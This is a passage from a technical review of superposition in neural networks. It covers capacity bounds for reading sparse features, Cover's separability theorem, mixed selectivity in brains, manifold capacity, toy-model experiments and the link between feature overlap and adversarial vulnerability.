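The width now grows with k instead of k². Vompa checked the theory on 40,000 simulated inputs per setting, across many settings with widths from 64 to 512 and 2 to 24 active features. When failures were rare, their rates were close to those predicted by a refined version of the formula. The formula itself is conservative.

The second factor of k comes from covering every set of k features in this way. This requires δ to be smaller than 1 divided by the number of sets. The logarithm of that number is roughly k ln(m/k), which multiplies the k already in front.

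Li and colleagues derive a sharper threshold for the easier task of telling which features are present. The readings of absent features scatter around 0 and those of active features around 1, with a typical error of √(k/d) in both cases. The highest of the m − k absent readings is about √(2 ln(m − k)) typical errors above 0, and the lowest of the k active ones is about √(2 ln k) typical errors below 1. One cut-off can separate the two groups only if these distances add up to less than 1, which requires

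d > k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same contrast for a decoder with a bias and ReLU. It identifies the active features in almost all inputs when up to order d/log m features are active. The limit for identifying them in every input is of order √(d/log m) with random directions and √d with directions that meet the Welch bound exactly.

The typical-case formula seems closer to a language model's ordinary use, but it is no guarantee against rare or hostile inputs. Concepts in text do not combine at random, and *Mathematics of Data Science* makes the same point about natural signals in general. This could help a network, since training can arrange the directions so that common combinations interfere little, or even helpfully, as with "December" and "Christmas". Vompa's counterexample is "Christmas in July", where "December" is missing. A trained network's directions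 also stay fixed, so if it misreads a combination once, it will misread it every time, and an adversary can search for such combinations.

### A worked example

The widths in this table are for a million features with random directions, ten of them active at once, and a permitted reading error of 0.5. The author calculated them from the formulas above.

| Decoder | Combinations it must handle | Formula for the width | Width |
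|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed linear map | All | 4k² ln(m)/ε² | 22,100 |
| One fixed linear map | Typical, with 1% failure | 2k ln(2m/0.01)/ε² | 1,530 |
| Linear map with a cut-off, presence only | Typical | k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))² | 550 |
| Sparse optimisation | All | 2e·k ln(m/(d√π)) | 395 |
| Sparse optimisation | Typical | 2k ln(m/d) | 170 |

The first two widths are sufficient at these sizes. The other three are rough because they come from formulas that become exact only for much larger problems. Even so, the same million features need anywhere from under 200 to more than 20,000 dimensions, depending on what the decoder must do.

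The required width grows slowly as the allowed failure rate falls. Reducing the failure rate in the second row from 1% to one in a billion raises the width only from 1,530 to about 2,820.

The simplest proof requires the width of 22,100 in the first row, which is far above the minimum. If features are either present or absent, adding up the failure probabilities for all 3 × 10⁵³ sets of ten lowers it to about 11,400. Carefully arranged directions need even less. The Kerdock construction from the previous section fits 8.4 million directions into 4,096 dimensions with no overlap above 1/64, so any ten active features cause an error of at most 10/64, or about 0.16. With up to 31 active features, the error stays within 0.5. *On Deterministic Sketching and Streaming for Sparse Recovery and Norm Estimation* (2012) shows more generally that directions built from error-correcting codes need less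 width than the random guarantee when m is not too large for the permitted overlap. These results don't show whether training finds such orderly arrangements.

### More possible features or more active ones

A network can use extra width to distinguish more possible features or to keep more of them active at once, but the number of features gained is very different in the two cases.

Under the typical-case formula, with the same error of 0.5 and failure rate of 1%, a fixed linear map at d = 4,096 can read 26 active features out of about 1.8 million possible ones. Doubling the width to 8,192 while keeping 26 active raises the number of possible features to about 640 trillion. If the number of possible features stays at one million, doubling the width raises the number that can be active only from 26 to 53.

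Other decoders give a different second figure but much the same pattern. With sparse optimisation, doubling the width raises the number of active features from about 370 to 850, slightly more than double because m/d also falls. If a linear map with random directions has to handle every combination, the number rises only from 4 to 6, because it grows with the square root of the width.

Rearranging the formula shows what the exponential gain depends on:

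m = (δ/2) exp(dε²/(2k))

The exponent contains the width divided by the number of active features. If a model is twice as wide but also has twice as many features active at a time, the number of possible features it can tell apart does not change.

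## Does a higher dimension make concepts easier to separate?

A linear readout can also sort inputs into two groups by comparing a weighted sum with a cut-off, which is a simpler task than recovering a feature's strength. Decades before the work on superposition, researchers used this task to argue for high-dimensional representations, because a linear readout can group the same inputs in more ways when the representation has more dimensions.

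### Two points per dimension

There are 2^N ways to sort N inputs into two labelled groups. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, used a theorem from classical geometry to find how many of them a linear readout can produce. Cover and Efron trace that theorem back to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826. If the cut-off is 0, the number is

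C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

where "N−1 choose i" is the number of ways to pick i items from N−1. The points must be in general position, which means that in any set of d or fewer, no point is a weighted sum of the others.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Linear boundaries in d dimensions can produce C(N, d) groupings of the first N points. If a boundary that produces one of these groupings can also pass through the new point, shifting it slightly can put the point on either side, so the grouping gives two new ones. Otherwise it gives only one. Forcing the boundary through a particular point uses up one dimension, so the first case applies to C(N, d−1) groupings. Therefore C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

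For four points in two dimensions, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 separable groupings out of 16. In three dimensions 14 are separable, and in four dimensions all 16 are. In general, every grouping is separable when there are no more points than dimensions, and exactly half are separable when there are twice as many points as dimensions.

In a wide layer, the change around this threshold is abrupt. At d = 4,096, the threshold is 8,192 points. The probability that a randomly chosen grouping can be separated falls from about 99.9995% with 7,800 points to about 0.0005% with 8,600.

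Doubling the width therefore doubles the number of points that a readout can group arbitrarily, but it squares the number of nearly perpendicular directions. Cover's threshold applies to arbitrary groupings, such as those made by flipping a coin for each input. The linear readout in the previous section could handle more than a million possible features and far more than 8,192 different inputs at d = 4,096 because its groupings were not arbitrary. Inputs that share a feature also share a direction in their activation vectors, which makes them easy to group.

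### Why the extra dimensions must be nonlinear

Giving a readout an adjustable cut-off is equivalent to keeping the cut-off at 0 and adding an extra entry that always equals 1. For four points in a plane, no three of them on a line, an adjustable cut-off therefore raises the count from 8 to 14 of the 16 possible groupings. If the points are the corners of a square, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the two missing groupings are *XOR* ("exactly one of the two entries is 1") and its reverse.

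To produce XOR, a readout ax + by + c would have to be positive at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its values at the first two points sum to a + b + 2c, which must be positive. Its values at the other two points have the same sum, which must be negative, so no such readout exists.

A third coordinate equal to the product xy solves the problem. The weighted sum x + y − 2xy is 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 0 at the other two corners, so a cut-off of 0.5 separates the two pairs. A single neuron can compute the product, because ReLU(x + y − 1) equals xy at all four corners.

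A linear map into a larger space does not make concepts easier to separate. If a matrix A turns the activation vector h into a longer vector Ah, a readout with weights b gives b·(Ah), which equals (Aᵀb)·h, so a readout with weights Aᵀb on the original vector gives the same result. Even if the new vectors have a million entries, they lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, so Cover's formula still applies with the original d.

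Neither kind of expansion adds information about the input, since both calculate the new entries from the old ones. A nonlinear expansion can only make existing information available to a linear readout. Cover extended the count to curved boundaries and found that a family of boundaries with q degrees of freedom has a capacity of 2q points. For example, adding a constant and all squares and pairwise products to 100 coordinates gives 5,151 numbers, which raises the capacity from about 200 points to about 10,300.

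### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have used the same argument to explain why many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and memory, respond to confusing combinations of things. A neuron has *nonlinear mixed selectivity* if its response to a combination differs from the sum of its separate responses to the parts. For instance, one recorded neuron responded to a particular object when that object came first in a sequence, and responded more strongly in one task than in another.

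In 2013, researchers reported on 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order. Four possible first objects, three remaining choices for the second and two kinds of memory test made 24 conditions. The researchers estimated how many of the 2²⁴ (about 17 million) groupings of these conditions a linear readout could produce reliably, and took the base-2 logarithm of that estimate as the dimension of the neural activity.

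The dimension reached its maximum of 24 as more neurons were included, some of them relabelled copies of recorded ones. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task gave a dimension below 8. A low dimension is expected from such neurons, because the identity of each object contributes at most three dimensions and the type of test contributes one.

The dimension was also lower when the monkeys made mistakes. In one test with 12 conditions, it was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials, although a decoder could identify both objects equally well on either kind of trial. The difference became negligible when the researchers removed the nonlinear part of the responses. On error trials, the monkeys therefore seem to have remembered the objects but lost the combined representation needed for choosing an action. Because this is a correlation,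 something else, such as a distraction, could have caused both the lower dimension and the error.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, a later study of mice, supports the same conclusion. The mice performed a navigation task in which the correct turn depended on the XOR of two cues. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex carried 86% less information about the XOR on error trials than on correct ones.

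### When mixing makes reading harder

Orhan and Ma reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* (2015). They calculated how accurately a decoder could recover individual stimuli that appear together, and found that some common forms of mixing greatly reduce accuracy.

For example, suppose two neurons represent two stimuli with strengths a and b, and each neuron has independent noise of the same size. If one neuron's response is a, its noise is the only error in reading a. If the responses are instead 0.6a + 0.4b and 0.4a + 0.6b, the decoder must take 3 times the first minus 2 times the second to recover a, which makes the typical error about 3.6 times as large. If both neurons respond with the average of a and b, no decoder can separate the stimuli.

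This kind of mixing is linear, so it adds no dimensions and moves the responses to different stimuli closer together. Nonlinear mixing can move them further apart. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) compared codes in which each neuron responds to one particular combination of feature values. They measured the distance between the two most similar responses, since half of this distance is the smallest noise that can make an ideal decoder choose wrongly.

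If stimuli have K features and each neuron responds to a combination of O of them, the squared distance between responses divided by the energy of the response is 2O/K. With six features, this ratio is six times as large when each neuron responds to a combination of all six as when it responds to a single feature. In many cases, codes based on combinations produced orders of magnitude fewer errors than single-feature codes for the same number of spikes.

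Codes that mix features also need many more neurons. With ten possible values per feature, a code for single features needs 60 neurons, a code for pairs needs 1,500 and a code for full combinations needs a million. Mixing can also make errors rarer but larger. An error in a code for single features usually affects just one feature, but in a code for full combinations all stimuli are equally far apart, so a wrong answer may have nothing in common with the right one.

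The monkey results and those of Orhan and Ma are compatible because they concern different tasks. Producing many groupings of a fixed set of conditions requires nonlinear combinations. Estimating each stimulus accurately requires responses that remain distinguishable despite noise, and some kinds of mixing prevent this.

### From points to clouds

Cover's formula treats each input as a single point, but a concept such as "dog" applies to many inputs. Photographs of dogs in different poses and lighting produce a cloud of activation vectors, which researchers call an *object manifold*. A useful readout has to put the whole cloud on one side of its decision boundary.

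In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017), Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky calculated how many randomly labelled clouds a linear readout can separate. The *manifold capacity* is this number divided by the width. It is at most 2, the value for single points.

The lowest value comes from imagining that each cloud extends without limit in D directions. The readout's weights must then be perpendicular to all of those directions, or the reading would cross the cut-off somewhere in the cloud. With P clouds this uses up PD dimensions, and Cover's threshold applies to the d − PD that remain. Setting P = 2(d − PD) gives

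P = 2d/(1 + 2D)

At d = 4,096, this is about 51 clouds for D = 80 and about 200 for D = 20. Doubling the width has nearly the same effect as halving the dimension of each cloud. Real clouds have limited extent, so their capacity lies between this value and the capacity for points. For clouds of a given shape, the number of separable concepts is proportional to the width.

The theory of Chung et al. handles realistic shapes by using the fact that the best boundary depends on at most one *anchor point* from each cloud. The anchor point moves when the other clouds change position or labels. The spread of its possible positions defines an effective radius and an effective dimension for the cloud, and a ball with the same radius and dimension has about the same capacity.

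The theory assumes random labels that are split evenly. Many real groupings are lopsided, such as "dog" against everything else, and these can be much easier to separate if the clouds are small enough.

### What deep networks do to the clouds

*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) measured these quantities in image classifiers. In AlexNet, the effective dimension of the clouds fell from above 80 in early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer. Their radius, relative to the distance between clouds, fell from above 1.4 at the pixels to 0.8. Capacity rose about tenfold from the level of randomly grouped points. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 showed similar patterns.

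An untrained network with the same architecture improved capacity very little, so most of the gain came from training. Cohen and colleagues then replaced the clouds with balls to compare the effects of reducing dimension and radius. In the last layers, reducing the dimension alone accounted for about 55% of the full capacity, while reducing the radius alone helped only slightly. They confirmed that the number of separable clouds grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons.

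Evidence from language models is less direct. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) trained linear classifiers to distinguish abstracts from six scientific fields. Within each model family, the topics were easier to separate in larger models and towards the final layers. The paper attributes the advantage of larger models to their higher dimension, but they also have more parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

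In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) tracked separability while a model worked through a problem. They gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning 256 logical expressions, each with 31 operations to solve in order. For each operation, they compared the activation vectors from expressions where its answer was true with those from expressions where it was false. They measured capacity as 2 divided by the number of random dimensions needed to separate the two sets of vectors.

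Capacity for an operation peaked just before the model wrote the answer, then dropped almost to its baseline. It rose again, less strongly, when a later operation used the result. But linear classifiers could still read the answer with over 90% accuracy while the model solved the next two operations. The answer was still present, but no longer in a form that almost any small set of dimensions would reveal.

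Throughout the process, the activation vectors varied along only about ten effective dimensions. Chun and colleagues interpret this as the model saving room by making only the currently relevant answers easy to separate. They found the same rise and fall in two other models and in a task written in ordinary language. The figure of ten comes from closely matched inputs for one kind of problem, so activations over all text could occupy many more dimensions.

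### The cost for generalisation

Easy separation can be a problem when a readout is trained on examples. By Cover's theorem, a readout from a layer with 4,096 dimensions can fit any labels on 256 points in general position, including random labels. A perfect fit on those examples is no evidence that the network represents the concept, so researchers have to test the readout on new inputs.

The recursion behind the theorem also shows how many examples are needed to determine a new point's label. After N examples, the label is still undetermined in C(N, d−1) of the C(N, d) groupings. In a wide layer, this share stays near 100% until there are about two examples per dimension, and it is still about 11% at ten. Real concepts are more regular than an average grouping, and learning methods that favour a wide gap between the groups usually do better.

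Nonlinear mixing can remove the regularity that lets a readout generalise. Suppose a readout learns to detect "red" from one red square and one blue square, using the smallest weights that fit. If the code has separate axes for red, blue, square and triangle, the weights are 1 for red, −1 for blue and 0 for the shapes, so the readout also classifies a red triangle correctly. If each combination of colour and shape has its own axis, the readout learns nothing about triangles and outputs 0 for a red one.

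With a code that has all eight axes, the same training gives a reading of 0.5 for a red triangle and −0.5 for a blue one, so the readout still generalises, but with half the strength. In exchange, the readout can learn groupings such as "red squares and blue triangles", which it could not learn from the four separate axes alone.

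## When do small trained networks store more features than they have dimensions?

The geometric limits in the earlier sections hold for every arrangement of feature directions, including arrangements that training may never produce. To find out which arrangements training does produce, researchers train small networks on artificial data whose features they know. Elhage and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2022, and most later work uses their network or a close variant.

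### The experiment

Each input is a list of m numbers, one per feature. With probability p a feature is active, and its strength is then a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is 0. The network has to compress this list into d numbers, with d smaller than m, and then rebuild it:

1. It multiplies each feature's direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results, which gives the activation vector h.
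2. For each feature i, it takes the dot product of h with that same direction, adds a constant, and applies ReLU.

In symbols,

output for feature i = ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Training adjusts the directions w and the constants b to reduce the *loss*, which here is the squared error of each output, multiplied by the feature's *importance* and summed over all features. Importance is a weight the experimenters choose to represent how much a feature matters to some task. Elhage and colleagues varied p, the importances, m and d. For comparison, they trained a linear version without the ReLU.

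One test used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before it. The linear network always stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions and did not store the other 15. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active, but as p fell it stored more than five. At first the overlapping features formed pairs with exactly opposite directions. The overlap began among the less important features and gradually reached the most important ones. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results in comments published with the paper.

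### Two features in one dimension

The first section's example of two features stored in a single number shows why sparsity matters. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A ReLU decoder misses both features when both are 1, which happens with probability p², so the average squared error is 2p².

The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always report the other as absent, which gives an average error of p. Sharing is better when 2p² < p, which means p is below 1/2. At p = 0.1, sharing gives an error of 0.02, compared with 0.1 for the alternative. At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01, a factor of 50. The error from sharing falls faster because it occurs only when two rare events happen at once.

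Shi and colleagues point out that this baseline is a little too weak. A network that drops a feature can output the feature's average value instead of 0, which lowers the error to p(1 − p). Sharing then has the lower error only when p is below 1/3. But if the sharing network also outputs a suitable small positive number for both features whenever the stored number is 0, it again has the lower error for every p below 1/2.

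With a linear decoder, having two features share a dimension does not reduce the total error. The decoder recovers only half of each feature's variance, so the total error is p(1 − p), the same as storing one feature and guessing the average of the other. This is why the linear networks never stored more than d features.

### Sharp borders

Importance shifts the balance. Suppose an error on the second feature counts I times as much as an error on the first. In the simple version, where the network reports a dropped feature as 0, there are three options:

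| What the network does | Cost |
|---|---|
| Shares the dimension | (1 + I)p² |
| Drops the second feature | Ip |
| Drops the first feature | p |

Sharing therefore gives the lowest loss when p is less than both 1/(1 + I) and I/(1 + I). The limit is 1/2 for equally important features, as before, and 1/11, or about 0.09, if one feature is ten times as important as the other.

Plotting which option has the lowest loss for each p and I gives a *phase diagram*, like the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam. Elhage and colleagues made one by training ten networks for each combination of importance (from 0.1 to 10) and activation probability (from 1 down to 0.01). The second feature was ignored, shared a dimension or had its own dimension, with sharp borders between these outcomes. The calculation explains the sharp borders, because each option's loss changes smoothly but the best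 option switches abruptly where two loss curves cross. A diagram for three features in two dimensions had similar borders.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment on the paper, solved the two-feature case exactly for networks without the constants b and found another region. When both features are important and often active, the best network stores something close to their sum and outputs about half of it for each. The outputs no longer distinguish the two features, but their average is a better estimate of each than 0.

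### Shapes and shares of a dimension

With more features, the network has more ways to arrange them. If features are rare, most nonzero inputs have only one active feature. When feature j is active alone, the network's reading of an absent feature i, before ReLU, is the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ times the strength of j, plus the constant bᵢ. If the overlap is negative, ReLU removes it and no error results. A slightly negative constant can also remove a small positive overlap, but it lowers the readings of active features. The trained networks compensate with slightly longer directions.

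The best arrangement therefore spreads the directions apart, with opposite ones preferred. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons that repel one another settle on a sphere.

"Toy Models of Superposition" trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and the features formed small groups. Each group formed a regular shape in its own few dimensions, perpendicular to all the other groups, so features in different groups did not interfere with each other.

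To describe such arrangements, we can ask what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call this the feature's *capacity* and define it as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)², where j runs over all features, including i

C is 1 for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 0 for a feature that the network does not represent. In the pentagon from the section on nearly perpendicular directions, each direction's squared overlaps with the others add up to 1.5, so C = 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5. The table shows the shapes that appeared in the trained networks, with a dedicated dimension for comparison.

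| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In every row the shares add up to the number of dimensions, d, which is the maximum possible. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, Cᵢ is the fraction of a feature's variance that a linear reading along its own direction can explain. As the section on decoders showed, linear readings of m features from d dimensions explain at most d/m of the variance on average, so the m shares add up to at most d.

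This total doesn't limit the number of usable features, because a ReLU decoder can read a rare feature almost perfectly even if its share is only 1/2.

Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the width d doubled the number of features these networks learned, provided there were many more features than dimensions. Exponential growth, described in the section on decoders, would require the number of active features, k, to stay fixed. Here each feature is active with fixed probability p, so every feature the network adds raises k. Elhage and colleagues use results from compressed sensing to show that d must be at least of order m·p·ln(1/p). Leaving out constant factors, this allows about 20 features per dimension at p = 0.01 and about 145 at p = 0.001.

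The shapes may matter less. Elhage and colleagues called them almost "too elegant to be true" and suspected they were partly a quirk of this network.

### A condition on the fourth moment

Scherlis and colleagues wanted a model in which they could calculate the best shares exactly. Their network has to output one number, the sum of vᵢxᵢ² over all features, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its importance. It has d neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features, and it adds up the results. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is then

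(κ − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where κ is the features' *fourth moment*, the average of x⁴. The first sum measures how far each feature's weight in the output is from the right value. The second measures interference, which appears in the output as products of unrelated features. A large κ makes interference relatively cheap.

If each direction has the best length for its share C, a feature contributes

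2(κ − 1)v²(1 − C) / (2 + (κ − 3)C)

to the loss. This falls to 0 as C rises to 1, but the shape of the curve depends on κ. At κ = 3 it is a straight line. Above 3 it is steep at first and then flattens, so the first half of a dimension reduces the loss more than the second half does, and dividing a dimension between features can pay. Below 3 the returns increase instead, and the best network gives the d most important features a dimension each and ignores the rest.

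A normal distribution has κ = 3, and sparse features usually have a higher κ. For example, if a feature is 1/√p or −1/√p with probability p/2 each, and 0 otherwise, its variance is 1 and κ = 1/p. Sharing can then help when p is below 1/3.

Even above the threshold, only features of intermediate importance share dimensions. Features with importance above some level λ each get a full dimension, and those below 2λ/(κ − 1) get none. The value of λ depends on the number of features and the number of dimensions available. The importance of features that share dimensions can vary by a factor of up to 4.5 when κ = 10, and about 50 when κ = 100.

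The value 3 is specific to this loss, so it is not a general test for superposition. Still, Scherlis and colleagues found that their phase diagram predicted the behaviour of two-layer networks with several other activation functions. The geometry generalized less well, since the quadratic network put all the features that shared dimensions into one large group instead of many small shapes.

### What changes in large systems

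In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied the network of Elhage and colleagues with many more features. Their main experiment used 10,000 equally important features, each equally likely to be active, with 50 active on average.

In narrow networks, some features had vectors of substantial length and the rest had vectors close to zero, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the width grew, more features had vectors of substantial length, until at a critical width the network represented every feature.

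A narrow network stores some features and ignores others because either choice adds to its loss. Ignoring a feature adds the same loss at any width. Storing it exposes it to interference from all the other stored features that are active at the same time, and this interference is worse in a narrow layer. If a narrow network stored every feature, the interference would add more loss than ignoring some of them, so the best solution is to drop some and reduce the interference among the rest.

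Guo and colleagues derived the critical width from this balance:

critical d ∼ k ln(m/k)

Here k is the average number of active features, and the formula leaves out a constant factor. It gives a width of about 265 for the main experiment. The width grows with k, rather than with k² as a single linear map would need to handle every combination of features. That makes sense because training minimises the average error, which rare bad combinations barely affect. Trained networks with different values of k matched the prediction.

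Even below the critical width, the networks always stored more features than they had dimensions. A network that stores d perpendicular features in d dimensions can add another that points opposite to one of them. The benefit is proportional to p, but the added error is proportional to p² because it occurs only when both features are active at once. A perpendicular arrangement is therefore never the best one for rare, independent features. The number of stored features per dimension was highest near the critical width.

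Below the critical width, the loss comes mostly from ignored features, grows in proportion to k and depends only weakly on width. Well above the critical width, the loss comes from interference, grows roughly with k² and falls as 1/d.

Real features are not equally common, so Guo and colleagues also tested frequencies that follow a power law. The networks stored the most frequent features first and gave them more room. Representing every feature took a wider network than when all features were equally common, but the total loss was lower. The theory approximates interference as normally distributed noise, and the tests covered only moderate differences in frequency.

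### Features that occur together

Words and concepts come in clusters, so treating features as independent is a simplification. Elhage and colleagues linked some features so that they were always active together. When there was enough room, the network gave linked features perpendicular directions. With less room, it put them side by side, so that their interference was positive. With still less, it merged them and stored only their combination. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, where their interference does little harm.

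The second of these outcomes need not cause any error. If two features always have the same strength f and the network stores both in one dimension with weight 0.71, the reading of each feature gets 0.5f from the feature itself and 0.5f from the other, which adds up to f. Half the signal is interference, but the network needs no ReLU to remove it. More generally, if all inputs lie in a d-dimensional subspace, a linear network can recover any number of features perfectly by projecting onto that subspace.

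Prieto and colleagues trained networks with the same design as those of Elhage and colleagues on Wikipedia text, and these networks use this effect. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" or any band member's surname when the word appeared alone, but the R² for each of these words was above 0.5 in real passages. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. In similar passages that did not mention the band, the negative constant and the ReLU usually suppressed the false signal.

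The networks relied on this helpful interference most when they were narrow. Words with related meanings formed clear clusters at d = 200 and weaker ones at d = 800. Clear clusters returned when training included *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights that is common in training language models. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the lengths of the directions. If the network filters out interference, each stored feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about m. A projection onto a d-dimensional subspace needs a total of only d, so weight decay favors it.

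Both mechanisms can operate in one network. In a test at d = 800, with a recovery score of 0.5 as the threshold, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 required a nonlinear decoder. That is almost six recoverable words per dimension.

These results fit the order of preference that Elhage and colleagues found. In the narrower networks, the twelve months lay in a circle, with neighbouring months close together because they tend to appear in the same passages. As the width grew, the months became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared. The first ten Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement at widths where the months had lost theirs, so a single network can arrange some features as if it had many dimensions to spare and others as if it had few.

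A circle or cluster does not prove superposition, though. Networks trained to do clock-like arithmetic also arrange numbers in a circle, although no two numbers occur together more often than any others. Similarly, Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, and its embeddings contained a map of the country. A linear probe on these embeddings could predict the positions of cities it was not trained on with an R² of 0.98. In such cases the network stores a few continuous quantities, such as latitude and longitude, which do not need overlapping directions.

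### Mixed neurons in networks with room to spare

All the explanations so far involve a shortage of dimensions, but Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that some neurons came to represent several features even in networks with at least as many neurons as features, where every feature could have its own neuron. Shi and colleagues call this *incidental polysemanticity* and trace it to the random initial weights. By chance, two features may start with the same neuron as their strongest one. If training also favours activity in few neurons, or if noise has a similar effect, both features can settle on that neuron and stay there.

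Adding spare neurons only slowly reduces the number of features that share a neuron by accident. As a rough illustration, suppose 100 features are each assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will. Getting the expected number below one takes nearly 5,000 neurons.

This kind of mixing might be avoidable. In another comment on the 2022 paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer reported that toy networks learned one feature per neuron when they had enough neurons, a different starting point and a different training method. In some cases, these networks seemed to perform just as well.

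### The cost in robustness

An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. When feature directions overlap, an attacker can do this by changing many features slightly at once so that their interference with a single reading adds up. Before the network adds the constant and applies the ReLU, an attack of a given size can move a feature's reading 1/√C times as far as it could without overlap, if the directions have length 1. For a feature with a tenth of a dimension (C = 0.1), that is about 3.2 times as far.

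Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition made their small networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, using attacks of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition appeared, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training networks to withstand attacks reduced superposition, but removing it completely took attacks with 80% of the input's length.

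This correlation could have other causes, since sparsity changed along with superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran more direct tests in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contained several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct answer was the class with the most total evidence. The network had to pass this evidence through a narrow linear layer. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

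They worked out the best possible attack from the class directions, and the attacks that a standard search found were very close to it, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. They then changed the amount of overlap in three ways:

- When the width equalled the number of classes, the directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.
- When the width stayed fixed and the number of classes grew, the network withstood fewer attacks.
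- When training kept one class perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs alone.

The same geometry explained why some attacks also work on other networks. Attacks transferred to separately trained networks 5% of the time when the input features were independent, but 98% of the time when strong correlations forced the networks into the same arrangement.

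The zero is not very surprising, because with one dimension per class the network can calculate exactly the totals that define the right answer. Any change that alters its answer then also alters the right one. Image classifiers have no such exact solution. Stevinson and colleagues trained some with a narrow layer just before the output on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They compared an attack's side effects on the other classes with the overlaps between class directions. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten, so overlap shaped the attacks much less when each class could have its own dimension. But according to Shi and colleagues, resistance to attack was low and roughly the same throughout, so other weaknesses must have remained.

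The problem can also occur in networks with a large nominal width. In a classifier with 384 dimensions and no narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that the activations mainly used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between attacks and overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that vulnerability can also arise without it.

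Evidence from networks without known features is mixed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be a main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability to these examples and features per dimension. For the image classifier ResNet18, they had to measure superposition indirectly, using the error sparse autoencoders make when reconstructing its activations. This error was lower for more robust versions of the network, which they took as a sign of less superposition.

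Bereska and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured how evenly activity spreads over the directions learned by sparse autoencoders and converted this into an effective number of features. As Shi and colleagues describe the results, training networks to resist adversarial attacks tended to raise this number for simple tasks and networks with ample capacity, and to lower it for complex tasks or small networks.

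The two results measure different things, so they do not strictly contradict each other. An autoencoder may reconstruct activations more accurately for reasons unrelated to overlap, and an even spread of activity over its directions need not mean that the network has more features. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence that overlap can cause vulnerability, but they do not show how much of ordinary networks' vulnerability comes from overlap.

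### What the small networks take for granted

In all the toy experiments, the researchers choose the features, how many there are, how often each occurs and how much each matters. The formulas for sharing and for the critical width depend on these values. Nobody knows these values for a language model, so the formulas cannot be used to calculate how many features a model of a given width stores.

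The toy network of Elhage and colleagues also has an unusual task. It has to reproduce its whole input, so storing any feature has some benefit. A language model is trained to predict text and can discard anything that does not help. Its later layers need to compute with features as well as read them. They can read features over several steps, using probes that differ from the feature directions, while the toy network reads them once, along the same directions it used to store them.

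Some of the published arrangements are also the best of many attempts. In one series of experiments with five neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss. This reveals which arrangement is best, but a single training run of a large model may end in a different one.

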